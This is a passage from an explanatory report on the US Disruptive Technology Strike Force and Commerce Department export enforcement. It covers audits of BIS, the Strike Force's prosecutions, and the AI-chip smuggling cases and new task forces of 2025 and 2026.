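BIS had few people to spare. The Senate subcommittee's Democratic majority staff reported the same month that BIS's budget was $191 million and that its funding for core export-control work had barely changed since 2010, after inflation. Over roughly the same period, its licensing workload had doubled to more than 40,000 licences a year. BIS had 11 export control officers in nine countries for end-use checks. Elsewhere it relied on pairs of agents flown in from the United States, who could visit each country only every two or three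 years.

Four large American chipmakers exported nearly 12 times as much to Armenia in 2023 as in 2021, while reports identified companies there that were helping Russia obtain chips. BIS made five Russia-related checks in Armenia in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years and none in neighbouring Georgia, which raised similar concerns.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations also found that BIS's core computer systems dated from 2006. Licensing officers could search for only one company at a time, and some searches failed if an officer typed "Inc." instead of "Incorporated". Investigators could not search the text of their own case documents. Monaco had promised "21st century data analytics" in the founding release. The Strike Force's analysts may have had better tools from the FBI or HSI, but much of the evidence they needed was in BIS's old databases.

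The subcommittee blamed BIS as well as Congress. BIS's rules let it treat a company as knowing about a violation if the company was aware of a high probability that one would occur. Officials admitted that they had never brought a case on this basis. From the start of the 2022 fiscal year to May 2024, they had reviewed the compliance programmes of only four semiconductor-related companies. Lack of staff may explain the small number of reviews, but it does less to explain why BIS never used the broader definition of knowledge.

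BIS officials replied that voluntary cooperation worked better than a single rule for businesses as different as manufacturers and distributors, and that larger fines were coming. They said they would do significantly more checks if they could hire more officers abroad. They asked Congress for about $75 million more a year, plus a one-time $100 million for computer systems. Fortune (2024) noted that the report appeared just as the incoming Trump administration was planning to shrink the federal government. Congress later provided extra money for export control officers.

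The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (May 2026) returned to the same problems, examining checks related to Russia and Belarus in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years. The auditors interviewed the eight specialists who chose which shipments to check and found that most did not know about or use BIS's targeting guidelines. One looked at shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. The specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, with spreadsheets.

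BIS accepted four of the six recommendations. It refused to assess how many high-risk shipments it should check, because it thought a target would encourage staff to rush. It also objected to comparing its checks with all American exports, most of which are outside its jurisdiction. It argued that the checks worked, because almost 20% of the Russia-related ones had led to unfavorable findings about the customer.

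The objection about total exports is fair, but the 20% figure is weak evidence. Of the 676 Russia-related checks, 38 found signs of a violation, or just under 6%. In another 94, officers could not complete the check or confirm what had happened to the goods. BIS had told the Senate subcommittee that about a quarter of all its checks ended in one of these two ways, so the Russia-related checks do not seem to have been better targeted than usual.

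A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), followed in June and covered China and Hong Kong. BIS had approved 642 checks on goods already shipped there between the 2020 and 2024 fiscal years. Auditors found 99 still open in the database, including 23 that nobody had carried out. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. Because specialists had not closed these files, they failed to open preliminary investigations in five cases and left Chinese parties off the internal watch list in 13.

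These lapses matter to the Strike Force because a local cell cannot pursue a lead that nobody passes on from the database. Fixing them would also cost less than hiring officers abroad, since in most of the 76 cases an officer had already made the visit. BIS managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors, partly because the database could not send reminders about overdue checks. BIS accepted both of the audit's recommendations and followed up the 13 cases. It did not plan to add reminders to the old database, which it intended to overhaul along with its other systems.

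## What it prosecuted, and what became of it after 2024

On 16 May 2023, three months after the launch, Olsen and Axelrod announced the Strike Force's first five cases. One was the Arizona scheme to supply brakes to Russian airlines. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Five Cases* (2023) describes the rest:

- Prosecutors in Brooklyn charged Nikolaos Bogonikolos, a Greek national, with acquiring more than ten kinds of sensitive technology for the Russian government. They said he also bought for two sanctioned Russian parties that worked for the intelligence services.
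- Prosecutors in Los Angeles charged Liming Li, a software engineer, with stealing source code from his employers and offering it to Chinese companies. The code was for measurement software in "smart" equipment that makes car parts.
- In northern California, prosecutors accused Weibao Wang, a former Apple engineer, of taking thousands of documents on the company's self-driving technology. He fled to China.
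- Prosecutors in Manhattan charged Xiangjiang Qiao, who was at large in China, with arranging to supply Iran with isostatic graphite, a fine-grained material used in rocket nozzles and the nose tips of long-range missiles.

The graphite case fits the Strike Force's purpose poorly. Qiao worked for a Chinese graphite manufacturer that the Treasury had sanctioned in 2014. The only US connection the Justice Department described was the financing, which included two transfers from a US bank worth just over $15,000. Even so, the department later counted the case among attempts to procure "sensitive U.S. technology."

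Olsen said the five cases showed that the agencies could accelerate investigations. The agencies may have sped up the charges, but the Strike Force could not have interrupted Qiao's alleged scheme, which ended in September 2022, five months before the launch.

### The first 14 cases

By its first anniversary the Strike Force had brought charges in 14 cases, of which seven involved Russia, four China and three Iran. BIS had issued Temporary Denial Orders against 29 entities, including airlines, freight forwarders and defence companies, according to the Department of Justice's *Fact Sheet* (2024). The department reported one guilty plea, from Kristina Puzyreva, a Canadian who admitted conspiring to launder money for a group that sent electronics for drones and guided missiles to Russia.

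Sorted by technology, the 14 cases look like this:

| What defendants allegedly sent, sought or stole | Destination | Cases | On the launch list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors and other microelectronics | Russia | 5 | No |
| Military and dual-use items, some for quantum cryptography | Russia | 1 | Loosely |
| Aircraft brakes | Russia | 1 | No |
| Self-driving source code | China | 1 | Yes, as AI |
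| Manufacturing software | China | 1 | Yes |
| Missile-detection designs | China | 1 | No |
| Accelerometers for aerospace and military systems | China | 1 | No |
| Graphite for missiles | Iran | 1 | Arguably |
| Parts for drones and ballistic missiles | Iran | 1 | No |
| Military, aerospace and firefighting technology | Iran | 1 | No |

At most four cases match the list, two of them only if it is read broadly. Quantum cryptography, which uses quantum physics to detect eavesdropping on a message, is a different technology from the quantum computing the departments had named. No case involved supercomputers or biosciences, and prosecutors charged no one with smuggling AI chips to China, which BIS had tried to prevent with its October 2022 rules.

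In three of the four China cases, the accused were employees who had allegedly taken their companies' files. In the fourth, Hans Maria De Geetere, a Belgian, was charged with exporting accelerometers. Two of the Russian electronics schemes also ran through mainland China or Hong Kong, and two of the Iranian cases relied on Chinese companies, so Chinese territory was a destination or a route in at least eight of the 14 cases.

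The department dated one of the Iranian cases, against four Chinese nationals, to January 2023, a month before the Strike Force was founded. The correct date is almost certainly January 2024, because the department presented all 14 cases as the work of the preceding twelve months and listed this one between a case from February 2024 and another from May 2023.

### Why so few cases matched the launch list

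A sceptic could conclude that officials talked about quantum computers and AI to make ordinary export enforcement sound more important. The overlap with Task Force KleptoCapture, a partner in all seven Russia cases, supports this view because both task forces could claim credit for the same arrests.

The war in Ukraine is a better explanation. The chips in the Russia cases were mostly ordinary, but Russia needed them for weapons it was using every day. Ilya Kahn, a businessman in Brooklyn and Los Angeles, allegedly exported hundreds of thousands of semiconductors to a sanctioned Russian company. Arthur Petrov, a Russian-German citizen arrested in Cyprus, allegedly bought chips for a supplier of Russian arms manufacturers. Agents with evidence of such shipments had good reason to act on it before looking for more advanced technology.

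Timing also helps explain the missing AI-chip cases. The chip rules were only four months old when the Strike Force began, and these investigations are slow. The Justice Department announced a Florida case in November 2025 over an alleged conspiracy that had started in September 2023. In 2024, the Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Megaspeed, a Singaporean company suspected of diverting chips, and that inquiry was still open in November 2026.

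This defence is strong for 2023 but weaker for each later year. Monaco put AI at the top of the Strike Force's priorities in February 2024. In June 2025, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, concluded that chip smuggling had probably occurred on a significant scale.

### The cases of 2024 and their outcomes

The Strike Force followed its two trade-secret cases of March 2024 with five more prosecutions in September. A year later the New York Law Journal article reviewed at least 20 cases and found that Russia was the final destination in more than half. All the others involved China or Iran. North Korea, the fourth country named in the founding release, was not the destination in any of them.

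Their review includes several items absent from the department's first-year list, such as engineering files on nuclear submarines and military aircraft, and laser welding tools that can help build nuclear weapons. Some defendants tried to carry goods to Iran in their luggage or post them to China, while others set up shell companies in several countries.

*United States v. Postovoy* was one of the more elaborate cases. Prosecutors alleged that Postovoy, a Russian citizen living in the United States, used his American and Hong Kong companies to buy microelectronics for drones from suppliers who did not know the parts were going to Russia. He was in custody awaiting trial in September 2025.

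Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California, had by then pleaded guilty to one count of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors said he had transferred more than 3,600 files from his employer, some containing blueprints for missile-detection technology, and had sought money from Chinese government programmes that recruit experts abroad. He faced up to ten years in prison.

Gong, Puzyreva, Patsulya and Besedin all pleaded guilty after their arrests. Wang and Qiao were in China, out of American agents' reach. For defendants like these, an indictment mainly restricts their travel and warns companies not to deal with them.

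### The memoranda of February 2025

Pamela Bondi issued more than a dozen memoranda within hours of her confirmation as Attorney General on 5 February 2025. She closed KleptoCapture, NSD's Corporate Enforcement Unit, the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and an initiative to recover the assets of corrupt foreign officials. *DOJ implements major changes to national security priorities*, a summary of the memoranda by the law firm White & Case, does not list the Strike Force among the closures.

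The Corporate Enforcement Unit was the closest of these bodies to the Strike Force. It belonged to the Counterintelligence and Export Control Section, whose lawyers help prosecute the Strike Force's cases, and since 2023 it had pursued companies over sanctions evasion and export violations. Bondi sent its staff back to their previous posts. In *Bondi DOJ Pivots on Approach to National Security Enforcement*, Ariail, Stanford and colleagues (2025) found the effect on staffing hard to predict, because most lawyers in the section spent only part of their time on the unit's cases. They saw no indication that the department would drop its open cases.

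Bondi also let local prosecutors bring some terrorism and sanctions charges without NSD's approval. White & Case understood this to apply only to cases tied to drug cartels and similar groups, which would leave cases involving hostile states under NSD's control. Ariail and colleagues were less certain, and thought a broader exemption might produce more and faster prosecutions, but with less consistency and less regard for diplomacy.

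President Trump had ordered the Attorney General to prosecute Iranian evasion of sanctions and export controls. In April 2025 the Strike Force received credit for charges against Iranians accused of trying to buy American parts for drones. The New York Law Journal wrote that September that the Strike Force "remains in operation", but expected its targets to change. One observer at BIS's annual conference had described enforcement against China as "hot, Russia not so much", and most of the Strike Force's cases had involved Russia.

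### The AI-chip prosecutions

In November 2025 the department announced that prosecutors in Tampa had charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, the first of a kind of case missing from the first-year record. The buyers allegedly used a front company called Janford Realtor, which had never sold any property. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), they exported 400 A100 chips and received more than $3.89 million from China. Agents stopped two further shipments, one of ten supercomputers and one of 50 newer H200 chips.

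The next case, Operation Gatekeeper, was much larger. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export, in a scheme involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, published that December, also announced charges against two other businessmen, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong. Workers in American warehouses allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with an invented brand's, "SANDKYAN", and exporters declared the chips as generic computer parts. The court set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026.

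Exporters still needed a licence to sell H200s to China after BIS relaxed its policy in January 2026, so smuggling the chip remained a crime. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* predicted that the agencies would stay focused on enforcement despite the looser policy. The law firm pointed out that more licensed trade would mean more licence conditions to police.

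The biggest case followed in March 2026, when prosecutors in Manhattan charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The indictment does not name the servers' manufacturer, but FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), a brief from another Washington think tank, identifies it as Super Micro Computer, which Liaw co-founded.

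The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to deceive the manufacturer's auditors, then reused some of the dummies for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker preparing the dummies, using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. An inspector who only counts boxes and reads labels could easily miss such a fraud. Agents arrested Liaw and Sun, while Chang remained a fugitive.

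Later that month, the FBI's work led to three more arrests over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million. *AI Chip Smuggling*, from the British research institute BISI, reports that the suspects had signed certificates falsely stating that the equipment was not going to China. On 1 October 2026, agents in California arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company, on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million. An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold the equipment to the Chinese government, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

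In a joint statement with Commerce on 17 November 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations since President Trump's return to office. The departments put the value of the chips at "billions of dollars", a figure that depends heavily on how much of the $2.5 billion in the Liaw case reached China. They also reported that BIS agents and Singaporean police had inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive in June 2025, and that the Justice Department had then taken over the criminal investigation.

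The Justice Department did not credit the Strike Force in its announcements of the Tampa, Gatekeeper and Liaw cases. The Strike Force had no cell in Tampa, which might explain the omission in that case but not in the other two, because the prosecutors' offices in Houston and Manhattan were both founding members.

The agencies nevertheless worked together much as they had under the Strike Force's name. BIS agents investigated all three cases with one or more of the FBI, Homeland Security Investigations and the Defense Criminal Investigative Service. Lawyers from NSD's export-control section helped prosecute each case.

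### Its status in late 2026

The charges of April 2025 appear to be the latest that officials publicly credited to the Strike Force. When the same two departments praised their record against technology smugglers in a joint statement in November 2026, they did not mention the Strike Force.

The Strike Force may still exist despite this silence. Bondi named the bodies she was disbanding, and neither department appears to have announced the end of this one. The new administration may prefer not to publicize a body its predecessor created. But the Strike Force had no separate budget or legal powers to abolish, so it could have lapsed without an announcement. The cooperation has clearly survived, but it is unclear whether the local cells and the Washington analysts still operate as a distinct body.

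In October 2026 John Eisenberg held Olsen's old post as head of NSD, and David Peters held Axelrod's at Export Enforcement. Neither mentioned the Strike Force in his comments on Lui's arrest.

On 5 November 2026 the Justice Department launched a Super Intelligence Task Force, whose purpose is partly similar to the Strike Force's. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for artificial intelligence. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward and Associate Deputy Attorney General Stephen Weiss lead the task force. Its job is to protect critical AI technology and prosecute misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, according to J News Network's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

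The Justice Department's new task force on AI misuse coordinates the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI and is its main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force (Dille, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the White House group (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). He knows the smuggling problem well because he was the U.S. Attorney in Manhattan when that office charged Liaw.

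So far the Justice Department's task force has concentrated on how companies use AI. On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) published guidance for prosecutors who assess compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the department promised in the memo not to become a "general regulator" of AI. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) established a third body that January, which deals with state AI laws and has no evident role in export enforcement.

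J News Network's account of the November launch does not suggest that the new task force has taken over the Strike Force's work, and it mentions neither export controls nor the Commerce Department. The two mandates could still overlap if a foreign government steals an AI model or smuggles the chips to run one.
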